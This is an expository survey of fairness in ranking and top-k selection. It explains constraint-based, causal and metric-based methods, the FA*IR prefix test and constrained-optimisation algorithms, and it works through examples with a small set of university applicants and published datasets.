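# Fairness in ranking and top-k selection: constraint-based, causal and metric-based methods

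## How rankings treat groups differently, and three ways to correct them

Fair ranking is a branch of computer science that studies how ordering people, or things people make and sell, affects members of different social groups. Employers use ordered lists to decide whom to interview, universities to decide whom to admit, and search engines to decide what to show first. The field is young. Fang, Singh and Tao (2024), in *Fairness in Search Systems*, count seven publications on fairness in search for 2014 and 58 for 2021. They all address the problem that a list sorted by score can leave one group almost absent from the top, even when the scoring formula doesn't use group membership.

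In score-based ranking, a person writes a formula that gives each candidate (a person or item to be ranked) a score, and a computer sorts the candidates by score. In learned ranking, a model trains on past candidates whose order or later success is already known, then predicts an order for new ones. Often the user wants only the k best candidates and does not care about their order. This task is called top-k selection. For example, an office that sends out four identical offers is making a top-4 selection, while an office that interviews people one after another until it has filled its posts is using a ranking.

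### Eight applicants

*Fairness in Ranking, Part I*, a survey of score-based methods by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, uses a small set of university applicants as an example. Each applicant has three marks from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), for high-school grade average and for the verbal and maths parts of the SAT, an American admissions test. An applicant's score is the sum of the three marks.

| Applicant | Grades | Verbal | Maths | Score | Sex | Race |
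|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 | male | White |
| c | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 | male | Asian |
| d | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 | female | White |
| e | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | male | White |
| f | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | female | Asian |
| k | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | female | Black |
| l | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | male | Black |
| o | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | female | White |

The university interviews the top four applicants in rank order, so sorting by score gives interviews to b, c, d and e. Women make up half the applicants but a quarter of those interviewed, and neither Black applicant is interviewed. A learned ranker could order the same eight people differently. In the survey's example, a model that predicts success in science and technology degrees ranks k last, while a model for the humanities ranks her first.

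Sex and race are protected attributes, traits on which the outcome should not unfairly depend. Candidates who share a value associated with disadvantage form a protected group, which in most of what follows is the women. The most common standard of fairness is proportional representation, under which each group's share of the selection should roughly equal its share of the pool or some other stated target. For the women, that means two of the four interviews. The smallest change that achieves this is to replace e with f, so that b, c, d and f are selected.

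That list still opens with two men. If the university might fill its places before reaching the end of the list, it has reason to ask for proportionality in every prefix, meaning the first i positions for any i. Exchanging c and d achieves this. In the order b, d, c, f, women hold one of the first two positions and two of the first four.

Each change has a price in utility, the value of the list to whoever uses it. The simplest formula adds up the scores of the chosen candidates, writing Y(i) for the score of the candidate in place i:

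U = Y(1) + Y(2) + … + Y(k)

For the score-sorted four this gives 14 + 12 + 11 + 10 = 47. The formula ignores order, so a second version divides each score by a number that grows down the list:

U = Y(1)/log₂(2) + Y(2)/log₂(3) + … + Y(k)/log₂(k + 1)

The four divisors are 1, 1.58, 2 and 2.32, and the same four applicants now total 31.4. The discount accounts for position bias, the fall in attention from higher to lower places in a list. Fang and colleagues define it as the probability that a viewer examines the item in a given place, and researchers estimate it by tracking eye movements or by swapping items between places and observing the effect. The logarithm is a convention, and Zehlike and colleagues note that its base is an empirical matter. An admissions officer who reads all four files with equal care has no position bias within the top four.

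Utility loss is the share of the score-sorted list's utility that is lost when the list is changed. Replacing e with f lowers the sum from 47 to 45, a loss of 4.3%, or 2.7% with the discount. Also moving d above c raises the discounted loss to 3.2% but leaves the plain loss unchanged, because the plain sum doesn't depend on order. These losses are small for the university, but e loses an interview.

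### Why a ranking is not a set of separate decisions

Research on fairness in machine learning developed around yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or bail. Suppose the university had a pass mark of 10, so that applicants b, c, d and e passed. If it then concluded that f's score of 8 understated her ability and raised it to 10, she would pass too and nobody else's result would change. But when the university has only four interviews to offer, f can get one only if another applicant loses theirs.

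Fang and colleagues list this competition first among their reasons why definitions of fairness for separate decisions do not carry over directly to rankings. They add that a search system answers the same query repeatedly, so unfairness in one list can cancel out or accumulate over many. The right order may also depend on the user, as in a search for restaurants. The people in the list also have their own interests, in addition to those of the person reading it. Robertson's 1977 probability ranking principle, which holds that a system should sort items by their probability of being relevant to the user, came from library science, where the items were books.

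Competition also magnifies small errors. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), describes how slight biases in comparing candidates can lead to large disparities in outcomes when rank determines opportunities. Among the eight applicants, if d had received a 2 instead of a 4 on the verbal test, her score would be 9 and she would rank one place lower, behind e. She would still get one of four interviews, but if there were only three, she would miss out and the university would interview no women.

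### Whether to believe the scores

The 4.3% is a loss only if the scores are right. The men average 10.5 points and the women 7.5, and the maths test accounts for 1.75 points of that three-point gap.

Two extreme beliefs about scores appear in the literature. The first, called "what you see is what you get", is that scores accurately measure what matters, so a gap in scores is a gap in qualification. If so, f is a weaker applicant than e, and interviewing her in his place gives the university a weaker list and arguably wrongs him. The second, called "we are all equal", is that the groups are equally qualified and the whole gap comes from biased measurement. If so, the university should correct for the bias. The crudest way is to add three points to every woman's score, which raises d to 14 and f to 11. On the corrected scores, the original four applicants are worth 50 and the list with f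 is worth 51, so replacing e with f is a 2% gain instead of a 4.3% loss.

The scores alone cannot confirm either belief, because both concern qualities that nobody observes directly. Tracking students after admission helps only in part, because the university never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. Ferrara cites research in psychology and behavioural economics which found that human evaluators favour members of their own group and hold stereotypes about competence, and concludes that an algorithm that uses such judgements uncorrected treats prejudice as merit. This is good reason to doubt that every score is unbiased, but it falls well short of showing that bias explains the whole of any particular gap. In most cases, a belief somewhere between the extremes seems more natural.

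A university can also want two women in the top four while trusting every mark. *Fairness in Ranking* (Stoyanovich, Zehlike and Yang, 2023), a tutorial based on the survey, sorts methods by their underlying view of equal opportunity as well as by what they assume about scores. Under a formal view, the contest only has to treat everyone alike. Under a substantive view, it also matters how people came to the contest, and the selection may seek to make up for a history of disadvantage. A university might accept that f is less well prepared than e, attribute this to worse schooling, and interview her anyway. It would then use the same rule as a university that distrusts the scores, but it would regard the two lost points as a real loss worth accepting.

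The tutorial's tables show that these beliefs are spread unevenly between the two kinds of ranking. Of eight methods for score-based ranking, seven assume that the groups are equal underneath, and the eighth works under any belief. Of nine methods for learned ranking, only one relies on that assumption alone. Four treat the scores as accurate, three can be adjusted between the two beliefs, and one has a separate version for each. Comparing utility loss across the two kinds of ranking therefore tends to mean comparing methods whose designers disagreed about whether the loss was real.

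### Three families of methods

*A Tutorial On Intersectionality in Fair Rankings* (Criscuolo, Martinenghi and Piccirillo, 2025) divides the methods into three families. Constraint-based methods define fairness in terms of numbers of people, causal methods in terms of causes, and metric-based methods in terms of a quantity that comes in degrees.

Constraint-based methods set bounds on how many members of each group appear, such as "at least two women among the four", and look for the list with the highest utility that meets them. They are easy to use because they don't require an explanation of why the women scored lower, but they also don't justify choosing two as the minimum.

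Causal methods define unfairness as an effect of the protected attribute on the score along specified causal paths. For applicant f, this means estimating what her score would have been had she been a man. Someone must first draw a diagram of what influences what and estimate the strength of each influence. Criscuolo and colleagues give the example of a moving company that ranks workers by a score that depends heavily on their ability to lift weights. Sex affects the score through lifting ability, and the company has to decide whether that path is a fair basis for hiring. It can't settle this from the data alone. If sex also affects the score directly, through the prejudice of whoever assigned it, the demands of the job don't justify that effect.

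Metric-based methods measure how unfair a ranking is and then minimise or limit that unfairness. For the eight applicants, the simplest measure is the absolute difference between the women's share of the interviews and their share of the pool. This is 0.25 for the list sorted by score and zero once f replaces e. Other measures take account of order. The first measures designed for rankings did so by comparing the shares at several depths of the list.

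Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Fair Top-k Query on Alpha-Fairness*, argue for graded measures over bounds. If a user sets a bound too strictly, no list may satisfy it, and the user has to keep loosening it by trial and error. If the bound is too loose, the method may return a list that barely passes when a much fairer one was available. This argument is stronger when the user can only adjust the scoring formula, which is the case they study. It is weaker when a computer can rearrange the list freely, since a bound of two women in four is then easy to meet. An applicant or a court can also check a bound by counting, which isn't possible with a graded measure.

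Some methods fit more than one family. *Fair Bubble Sort* (Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues, 2026) turns a graded measure of fairness into a bound. Among the eight applicants there are 16 pairs of a man and a woman. In the score-sorted list, the man ranks higher in 12 of them and the woman in four, a difference of eight. Dividing that difference by the total of 28 pairs and subtracting the result from 1 gives a fairness value of 0.71. The user sets a minimum value, and the algorithm swaps neighbours until the list reaches it. Each swap of a man with the woman directly below him reduces the difference by two, so a minimum of 0.85 takes two swaps and perfect balance takes four. Ferrara and colleagues proved that no list that meets the minimum is closer to the original, when closeness is measured by counting reversed pairs equally.

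This requirement resembles both a constraint and a metric. It sets a threshold that a list passes or fails, but the threshold applies to a correlation over the whole list rather than a count of group members near the top. For example, if the two exchanges are c with d and l with o, the list meets the minimum of 0.85, but its top four still contain one woman.

Others classify the methods differently. Liu and colleagues divide them into those that change the ranking result and those that change the scoring scheme. Criscuolo and colleagues classify one method of the second kind, which searches for new weights that satisfy a fairness test, as constraint-based. Fang and colleagues list seven ways to classify methods, including whether fairness applies to individuals or groups, whether it applies to the people searching or the people in the list, and whether every list must be fair or only a long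 series of lists taken together. They describe their own scheme as "neither hierarchical nor orthogonal", which is also true of the three families used here. The families are still useful because each is prone to a different kind of mistake. A bound may be based on a poor target, a causal method may rely on a wrong diagram, and a metric may not measure what people care about.

### Group data, utility and the point of intervention

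Whether a university could use a method depends on what group data the method requires, how it defines utility, and where in the process it intervenes. Knowing only that the method is constraint-based, causal or metric-based is not enough to decide.

Methods differ widely in the group data they need. Some handle a single attribute with two values, while others allow many values or several attributes at once. Treating attributes one at a time can leave the absence of some combinations unnoticed. Criscuolo and colleagues describe a top six that has three women and three men, and two Hispanic, two White and two Black candidates, but no Black woman and no Hispanic man. The eight applicants show a simpler failure, since the list b, c, d, f is balanced by sex but, like the list it replaced, has no Black applicant. Age and income are harder to handle because most methods need categories, so someone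 has to choose where "older" begins. In 2022 Zehlike and colleagues knew of no fair-ranking method for attributes on a continuous scale, a gap that *Fair Bubble Sort* addresses by using only the order of the values. Fang and colleagues point out that many companies have no group data at all, for legal or privacy reasons. Inferring the data introduces errors.

Utility may be the plain sum of scores, the discounted sum, or a true quality that the scores are thought to distort. Utility can also be part of the definition of fairness. Some methods require exposure, the attention a candidate can expect from the positions the method assigns, to be proportional to merit, which they usually measure by the score. Stoyanovich and colleagues observe that these methods tend to treat the scores as trustworthy, while methods that keep utility out of the fairness definition tend to treat them as suspect.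 For example, a university that suspects its admissions test of bias would have little reason to allocate attention in proportion to the test results.

Zehlike and colleagues distinguish three points at which a method can intervene in score-based ranking. It can change the distribution of scores, as the three extra points for each woman did. It can change the scoring function, for instance by giving the maths test less weight. Or it can change only the resulting ranking, as exchanging e for f did, which is known as re-ranking or post-processing. For learned rankers, the corresponding points are before, during and after training. Cleaning the training data works with any model, but later stages may undo the effect. Building fairness into training usually gives the best balance between fairness and accuracy, according to Ferrara, but it ties the method to one kind of model. Re-ranking suits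 a running system that nobody wants to retrain. But it inherits the model's errors, and Fang and colleagues warn that it can amplify the bias of an unfair model.

The point at which a ranking is corrected can determine whether a goal is reachable. Applicants b, c and e all beat f on both tests, and b and c also have better grades, while e's grades equal hers. No set of positive weights on the three marks can place f above any of these three men. The same holds for k and o, so a university that only adjusts its weights cannot get more than one woman into its top four. Re-ranking can add a second woman in one step, by placing f above a man who matches or exceeds her on every mark. Liu and colleagues object to very similar outcomes because they discriminate against the individual with the better record. Someone who believes that the marks understate women's ability would reply that e's record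 only appears better.

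## FA*IR: a statistical test at every prefix

A re-ranking method can place f above e, but it needs a rule for when to do so. An unbiased process would not always give women exactly two of every four places, so having only one woman among the four interviewed could be due to chance. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017) proposed FA*IR, which changes a ranking only when there are so few protected candidates near the top that chance is an unlikely explanation.

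FA*IR models chance with a coin-tossing procedure from earlier work by Yang and Stoyanovich. The user chooses p, the target share of protected candidates. The procedure then fills a list by tossing a weighted coin for each place. With probability p it adds the best remaining protected candidate, and otherwise it adds the best remaining candidate from the other group. Every list it produces counts as fair, including the rare ones that open with a long run of candidates from the other group.

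### The table of minimum counts

Let X be the number of protected candidates in the first i places. Under the coin-tossing procedure X has a binomial distribution, so the probability of x or fewer is

P(X ≤ x) = Σ C(i, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁱ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, x

where C(i, j) is the number of ways to choose j places out of i. A prefix with x protected candidates passes if this probability is above a significance level α, which Zehlike and colleagues set at 0.1. A ranking passes if all its prefixes do. The formula depends only on i, p and α, so a computer can work out the smallest passing count for each prefix in advance and then check any ranking by counting.

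Suppose the university sets p at 0.5. The probability that the first three places all go to men is 0.5³ = 0.125, which is above 0.1, so that prefix passes. The probability of four men in the first four places is 0.0625, so those places must include at least one woman. One woman is still enough in the first six places, where the probability of one or none is 0.109. In the first seven, that probability drops to 0.0625, so the minimum rises to two.

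| Places counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of women | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Women in the score-sorted list | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Probability of that many or fewer | 50% | 25% | 50% | 31% | 50% | 66% | 50% | 64% |

The score-sorted list meets every minimum, so the method returns it unchanged, with one woman among the four interviewed.

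A quota of one half in every prefix would reject this list at the second place. The test accepts it because large shortfalls are common in short lists, and a quarter of all fair lists open with two men. Large proportional shortfalls are less likely to occur by chance in longer lists. With p at 0.5, the test requires one woman in the first four places, 40 in a list of 100, and 463 in a list of 1,000. The share the method guarantees is therefore lower than the target p. A university that wanted the test to require two women among its four interviews would have to set p at about 0.68.

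Because of this tolerance, the test can also miss real bias. If a process gave each place to a woman with probability 0.25, half the intended rate, its top four would still pass 68% of the time.

Checking every prefix catches some lists that look acceptable overall. Zehlike and colleagues collected search results from XING, a job site used mainly in German-speaking countries. Women made up 27% of the top 40 for "economist", but the only woman in the top ten was in first place. With p at 0.4, a list needs at least one woman in its first five places and two in its first nine, so the "economist" list passes at the fifth place and fails at the ninth. The "copywriter" list fails at the fifth place because the only woman in its top ten is seventh.

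### Correcting for many tests

Each additional prefix gives a fair list another chance to fail by bad luck. In the eight-place table, a fair list can fail only at the fourth and seventh places. One in 16 fair lists fails at the fourth place because it opens with four men. Another one in 32 fails at the seventh because it has one woman in the first four places and none in the next three. Together, these failures make up 9.4% of fair lists, just under the intended 10%, so the table needs no correction. But adding a ninth place, where the minimum rises to three, raises the false rejection rate to 12.9%, and with 12 places it is 14.6%.

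The remedy is to test each prefix at a stricter level, α_c, chosen so that a fair list fails at least one test with probability α. If the k tests were independent, Šidák's correction would give α_c = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k), or about 0.001 for 100 places. But prefixes overlap, and a list with plenty of women in its first 50 places is unlikely to fail at the 51st, so Šidák's correction would lower the minimum counts more than necessary. Zehlike and colleagues instead divide the list into blocks that end wherever the minimum rises, and add up the probabilities of all the ways to pass. For p = 0.5 they obtain an α_c of 0.0207 at 100 places and 0.0096 at 1,000.

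The original procedure did not work for very short lists with a low p. Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo (2020) fixed this in *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups*, using the fact that the minimum counts are whole numbers. Gradually lowering α_c therefore changes the table only occasionally, which limits the number of tables to search. Their algorithm narrows the search until no other table lies between the remaining ones, then picks the one whose false rejection rate is closest to α.

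### Two queues

The algorithm builds the list from two queues, one of protected candidates and one of everyone else, each sorted from highest score to lowest. At each position, it checks the table for the minimum number of protected candidates. If the list would fall below that minimum without another protected candidate, the algorithm adds the first one in the protected queue. Otherwise, it compares the candidates at the front of the two queues and adds the one with the higher score.

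With p at 0.68 and four interviews, the minimum numbers of women in the first one, two, three and four places are 0, 0, 1 and 2. Applicants b and c take the first two places because both outscore d, the highest-scoring woman. The third place must go to a woman, but d would have taken it anyway because she outscores e. The fourth must also go to a woman, so f, with 8 points, is interviewed instead of e, with 10. The final ranking is b, c, d, f.

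The order within each group never changes, so no woman can lose a place to a lower-scoring woman. Zehlike and colleagues measure utility by the loss of the worst-treated individual rather than by total score. A candidate's loss is the gap between their score and the lowest score ranked above them, which for e is two points. Among all lists that pass the test and keep each group in order, the algorithm minimizes the largest loss among excluded candidates, and then the largest loss among those on the list. The proof uses two facts: once each group keeps its order, the number of protected candidates determines who is selected, and the algorithm never promotes a protected candidate over a higher-scoring candidate unless the table requires it. If the protected queue runs out, however, the lower part of the list may fail the test.

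### What re-ranking cost in the experiments

The 2017 experiments used data from COMPAS, German credit ratings, scores generated from the published distribution of SAT results, and the XING profiles. COMPAS is an American tool that predicts reoffending from a questionnaire, and the task was to list the people least likely to reoffend, who might be considered for a pardon. Zehlike and colleagues set p to a multiple of 0.1 near each group's share of the pool. In the table, utility loss is discounted by position, and the last column shows how many places were lost by the person on the list with the largest utility loss.

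| Data and protected group | Share of pool | List length | p | Share when sorted by score | Share after re-ranking | Utility loss | Places lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, African Americans | 51.2% | 1,000 | 0.5 | 25% | 46% | 1.4% | 319 |
| COMPAS, men | 80.7% | 1,000 | 0.8 | 73% | 77% | 0.0% | 161 |
| COMPAS, women | 19.3% | 1,000 | 0.2 | 28% | 28% | 0.0% | 1 |
| German credit, women | 69.0% | 100 | 0.7 | 74% | 74% | 0.0% | 0 |
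| German credit, under 25 | 14.9% | 100 | 0.2 | 9% | 15% | 0.2% | 7 |
| German credit, under 35 | 54.8% | 100 | 0.6 | 24% | 50% | 0.9% | 30 |
| SAT, women | 53.1% | 1,500 | 0.6 | 49% | 57% | 0.04% | 365 |

The researchers sorted the XING lists by a score they built from experience, education and profile views. These lists already passed the test at targets of 0.3 or 0.4.

Utility losses are small because the top places carry the most weight and barely change. Some individuals fare much worse than these averages suggest, such as the person who dropped 319 places in the COMPAS list. The 1.4% loss for that list is only as reliable as the COMPAS scores, which critics say overstate the risk posed by African Americans.

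Zehlike and colleagues compared FA*IR with a method by Feldman and colleagues, which gives each protected candidate the score of the person at the same relative position in the other group. FA*IR usually lost less utility, but it often promoted fewer protected candidates. In the COMPAS list, the share of African Americans reached 46% with FA*IR and 51% with the Feldman method. The losses are easier to compare for under-25s in the credit data, where both methods brought the group's share to 15%. There, FA*IR lost 0.2% of utility and the Feldman method lost 0.5%.

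### Several protected groups

Running the test separately for each group can produce conflicting requirements. Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups*, give the example of a credit list with two protected groups, young White and older Black applicants, each with a target of 0.3. Both tables require a first protected candidate by the seventh place, but neither determines which group that candidate should come from. Merging the groups avoids the conflict, but then the group whose scores are more affected by bias ranks below the other.

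The extension of FA*IR to multiple protected groups replaces the coin with a weighted die that has one side per group. For two protected groups, a prefix passes if P(X₁ ≤ x₁ and X₂ ≤ x₂) is above α. Each prefix no longer has a single minimum, so a tree of permitted combinations replaces the table. With targets of one third each, the first four places can pass with two people from one protected group or one from each, and the requirement at the fifth place depends on which combination occurred.

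The algorithm takes the most probable branch wherever the tree splits, even if another would give higher scores. Zehlike and colleagues argue that choosing by score would favour White women over Black women if bias lowered Black women's scores more than White women's. With this rule, the algorithm no longer guarantees the best possible utility.

In a COMPAS list of 500, the merged version included nobody under 25. Setting a separate target for each age group, equal to its share of the pool, added people under 25 but raised the discounted utility loss from 0.1% to 3.5%. With more ambitious targets of 25% each for three groups that made up 2.8%, 1.2% and 13.4% of the pool, the loss was 18%.

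Long computing times are also a serious obstacle. The number of branches can grow exponentially with the length of the list. The researchers also found no formula for the corrected significance level, so they estimate it by testing simulated rankings. A tree for 100 places and six protected groups takes several weeks to compute, though users can share and reuse it as long as the targets stay the same.

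### Groups, scores and the target

The method requires every candidate's group. It also ranks candidates within each group by score, which is a problem when bias varies inside the group. If the university protects women, f with 8 points will always come before k with 7, even if k, who is Black, lost more points to bias than f did. Making Black women a separate group would address this, but the groups would be smaller, and the test reveals little about small groups.

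FA*IR treats scores less consistently between groups. The 2022 paper defends the choice of branches by saying that scores are comparable only within groups. But wherever the tree does not require a candidate from a particular group, the algorithm picks the highest-scoring candidate from any group. The original method also ranks b and c ahead of d because their scores, 14 and 12, are higher than d's score of 11. A university that believed men's and women's scores could not be compared would have no reason to accept that order.

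The test also does not justify its target proportion, p. Zehlike and colleagues expect users to know already that a ranking rests on unreasonable grounds, and to take p from a law or a voluntary commitment, such as the 12% goal for workers with disabilities in American federal agencies or the 40% minimum for women among candidates in larger Spanish voting districts. Even a well-founded goal may not be the right value for p. The 2022 paper cites research in which guaranteed representation raised selection rates in hiring without removing employers' biases, and suggests that a site might need a target of 60% women for women to receive half the clicks.

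A common objection to FA*IR is that it guards only against under-representation. A list that ranked all four women first among the eight applicants would pass. In the COMPAS data, women were 19.3% of the pool and 28% of the list, and the method did not change that share. Its designers intend this asymmetry because they aim to help a disadvantaged group and the legal targets they cite are minimums. This is reasonable when the disadvantage is well established, but it does not help a user who wants to check both groups for unexpectedly poor results.

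*hyperFA*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) offers a test that can work in both directions. It also replaces the coin with random draws from the actual pool, so each person drawn changes the odds for the next place. This matters most when the list includes much of the pool or a group is small. Two of the eight applicants are Black, and with p at 0.25 the coin version would not require either of them in eight places, because the probability of none is 0.1001. The version that draws from the pool requires at least one by the sixth place, though it still accepts a top four with none. For women, the minimum counts become 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 before any correction for multiple tests. The score-sorted list still passes, but it exceeds the minimum only at the sixth place, by one woman.

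Cartier van Dissel and colleagues applied the two-sided test to a group of university students ranked by grades. All the women were in roughly the top 70% of the list. Random ordering would produce a result at least this extreme 1.68% of the time, so the new test flagged the ranking as unfair, while the coin version did not. Neither test uses the grades, so the result cannot distinguish biased grading from better work by the women.

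## Bounds for every group: ranking as constrained optimisation

FA*IR calculates its table of minimum counts from a coin-toss model, but the re-ranking step needs only the finished table. A university could instead take the numbers from a law or choose them itself. In *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017) let the user set a minimum and a maximum for every group in every prefix, and an algorithm looks for the most valuable ranking within those bounds. Their motivating example is a set of images of computer scientists who differ in gender, ethnicity and age. They prefer fixed bounds to a bonus for variety because a bonus cannot correct the list when one group's items score far above the rest.

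### Values, places and bounds

The method starts from a table of values, in which W(i, j) is the value of putting candidate i in place j. For discounted utility, that is the candidate's score divided by log₂(j + 1). These are the values for the five highest-scoring applicants and the four interviews:

| Applicant | 1st place | 2nd place | 3rd place | 4th place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 14.00 | 8.83 | 7.00 | 6.03 |
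| c | 12.00 | 7.57 | 6.00 | 5.17 |
| d | 11.00 | 6.94 | 5.50 | 4.74 |
| e | 10.00 | 6.31 | 5.00 | 4.31 |
| f | 8.00 | 5.05 | 4.00 | 3.45 |

A ranking picks one cell from each column and never uses a row twice. Let x(i, j) be 1 if candidate i takes place j and 0 if not. This grid of ones and zeros is called the assignment matrix, and the task is to maximise

Σ W(i, j) · x(i, j), summed over all candidates i and places j

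while keeping, for every group g and every prefix of t places,

L(t, g) ≤ number of members of g in the first t places ≤ U(t, g)

Without the bounds, this is a standard matching problem with a well-known fast solution. With them, the fast exact algorithms need three conditions on W. If candidate i₁ is better than i₂, and place j₁ is higher than j₂, then:

- W(i₁, j₁) ≥ W(i₂, j₁)
- W(i₁, j₁) ≥ W(i₁, j₂)
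- W(i₁, j₁) + W(i₂, j₂) ≥ W(i₁, j₂) + W(i₂, j₁)

Under the first two conditions, a better candidate is worth at least as much as a worse one in the same place, and any candidate is worth at least as much in a higher place as in a lower one. Under the third, the Monge condition, putting the better of two candidates higher never lowers their total value. For example, b first and d second are worth 20.94 together, but 19.83 in the reverse order. All three conditions hold whenever the value is a score multiplied by a weight that decreases down the list. They can fail if the places are different jobs that require different skills.

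### When each candidate belongs to one group

If the groups don't overlap and the user sets only maximums, a greedy algorithm finds the best ranking. It fills the places from the top, each time adding the highest-scoring remaining candidate who doesn't push a group over its maximum.

Suppose women must hold at least half of each prefix, rounded down. The first one, two, three and four places must then include at least 0, 1, 1 and 2 women. With only two groups, this is the same as allowing at most 1, 1, 2 and 2 men. Applicant b takes the first place. Applicant c would be a second man in the first two, so d takes the second place and c the third. Applicant e would be a third man in the first four, so f takes the fourth place. The order b, d, c, f has a summed utility of 45 instead of 47, and a discounted utility of 30.4 instead of 31.4.

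Rounding matters in such a short list. If the university rounded halves up instead of down, a woman would have to come first, and the best order would be d, b, f, c. The same four people would get interviews, but the discounted loss would rise from 3.2% to 7.6%.

An exchange argument proves that the greedy algorithm is exact. At the first place where a best ranking differs from the greedy one, the greedy candidate either appears further down or is missing. If they appear further down, swapping the two candidates cannot lower the total, by the Monge condition. The swap also breaks no bound, because the algorithm has already checked the maximum for the greedy candidate's group, and no other member of that group stands between the two places. If the greedy candidate is missing, they replace the candidate in that place. Repeating this turns the best ranking into the greedy one without losing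 any value.

With three or more groups, a minimum for one group no longer amounts to a maximum for another. Celis and colleagues handle minimums and maximums together by turning the ranking into a network flow problem. Each group has a chain of links, and each selected candidate is a unit of flow that travels along its group's chain and leaves at a place in the ranking. Link capacities enforce the maximums, and large rewards for using certain links enforce the minimums. The method is still exact, but its running time grows roughly with the number of candidates times the square of the number of places.

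### When groups overlap

The greedy algorithm can fail to find the highest-scoring selection when candidates have several relevant attributes. Suppose the university has two interviews and will give at most one to a man and at most one to a White applicant. The greedy algorithm first picks b, a White man, which reaches both limits. The second interview must then go to f, for a total of 22 points. Choosing c, an Asian man, and d, a White woman, gives 23.

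Celis and colleagues also give an exact algorithm for overlapping groups. It sorts candidates into types, one for each combination of attributes that occurs. Within a type, higher scorers come first, so the algorithm only needs to track how many candidates of each type it has placed. It finds the best list for each set of counts by extending the best lists that are one place shorter. The eight applicants fall into six types by sex and race. With six types, a list of 100 places can involve up to about a trillion sets of counts.

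A faster algorithm finds an approximate solution when all the bounds are maximums. It goes through the cells of the value table from highest to lowest, accepting each one that breaks no bound, and then fills any empty places. If no candidate has more than Δ properties, the resulting ranking has at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the best possible value. This holds because accepting one cell can displace at most one choice for the same candidate, one for the same place, and one for each of the candidate's properties.

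The final step can give a group up to twice its maximum number of places. With sex and race, Δ is 2, so the guarantee is a quarter of the best value, and all four interviews could go to men despite a limit of two. Celis and colleagues acknowledge that such a violation effectively erases the bound, though they expect better results in practice. The guarantee also requires a large pool. At every place, the number of candidates whose groups' maximums all rise there must be at least the length of the whole list. If men and White applicants could each hold at most half of every prefix, rounded up, neither maximum would rise at the second interview, so only f and k would count, two short of the required four.

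Some of these limits are unavoidable. When candidates can have three or more properties, even deciding whether any list meets the maximums is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. For example, if each property may appear only once, filling ten places means finding ten candidates with no properties in common, which is a known hard problem. Allowing violations up to a fixed factor does not make the general problem easy. Even when a valid list is known to exist, getting within a factor of about Δ/log Δ of the best value is NP-hard. Celis and colleagues left open the case of exactly two properties.

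Those results describe the worst cases. In *Optimal Fair Ranking* (2024), Parletta and Napoli tested the exact and greedy algorithms on real data, capping each group's share of every prefix at its share of the pool. For lists of 100 from a pool of 3,251 chess players, grouped by sex and race, the greedy list was worth almost as much as the best one, and the greedy algorithm was about a million times faster. The small difference in value may partly reflect the data, since strong players' ratings are close together. On 4,494 images of workers in 94 occupations, the greedy algorithm took about 0.2 seconds, while the exact one would have needed a table with 100⁹⁴ entries. Parletta and Napoli conclude that the exact method becomes impractical with more than about three properties.

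### Unequal treatment within groups

Under any such bounds, two items of equal value can have very different chances of appearing. Celis and colleagues accept this for web pages but say that ranking people may need further thought.

One problem arises when a single person can meet two requirements. Suppose the university wants at least two women and at least one Black applicant among the four people it interviews. The best choice is b, c, d and k, with 44 points. Because k is a Black woman, she meets both requirements and displaces f, a woman with a higher score. This would not happen if the bounds covered only sex, because the best list would take the highest scorers of each sex.

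Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich (2019), in *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints*, call a selection in-group fair if it takes the best members of each group. They measure departures from this in two ways. The first divides the lowest score among a group's selected members by the highest among its rejected members, capped at 1. For the women here, that is 7/8, or 0.875. The second computes a ratio for each selected member and keeps the lowest. The ratio is the total score of the selected group members who scored at least as high as that member, divided by the total for all group members who did. For k, the ratio is (11 + 7)/(11 + 8 + 7), or 0.69.

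The harm tends to fall on lower-scoring groups, because the minimums matter for those groups. In an example by Yang and colleagues, 12 candidates compete for places on a four-person committee that must have two men and two women and include White, Black and Asian members. The highest-scoring committee, with 373 points, includes the two best men, who are also the two best White candidates, but neither of the two best women. A committee with 372 points includes both the top woman and the top man. By the first measure, choosing it instead raises the women's value only from 0.90 to 0.91, while the men's falls from 1 to 0.93. No permitted committee has a higher value for its lowest-valued group.

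To find such selections, Yang and colleagues first maximise the lowest in-group value, then the second lowest, and so on. They tested this on 5,110 people from an American medical survey, scored by their number of medical visits, with minimums for eight racial groups and two age groups. Before balancing, some groups had in-group values below 0.1, and young people and American Indians fared worst. The minimums reduced utility by 28% to 34%, and balancing reduced it by only another 1% to 7%, though it left some groups worse off, including White respondents. Because the number of medical visits does not measure merit, the test shows how the trade-off works but not how rejected applicants would judge it.

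### Strong candidates who fall a long way

Bounds can also push individuals far down a list while barely changing its total value. Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2020), in *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking*, divide each candidate's new place by their original place and call the largest ratio the underranking of the list. In the order b, d, c, f, applicant c moves from second to third (a ratio of 1.5) and applicant e moves from fourth to fifth (1.25), so the underranking is 1.5. This measure is strictest at the top, since a fall from first to second counts as much as one from 100th to 200th.

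Some underranking is unavoidable. Suppose 100 men outscore 100 women, and men may hold at most five places in each block of ten. The men then need 20 blocks, so the last man falls from place 100 to place 195 at best. In general, if a group may hold at most a share α of each block, no algorithm can guarantee an underranking much below 1/α.

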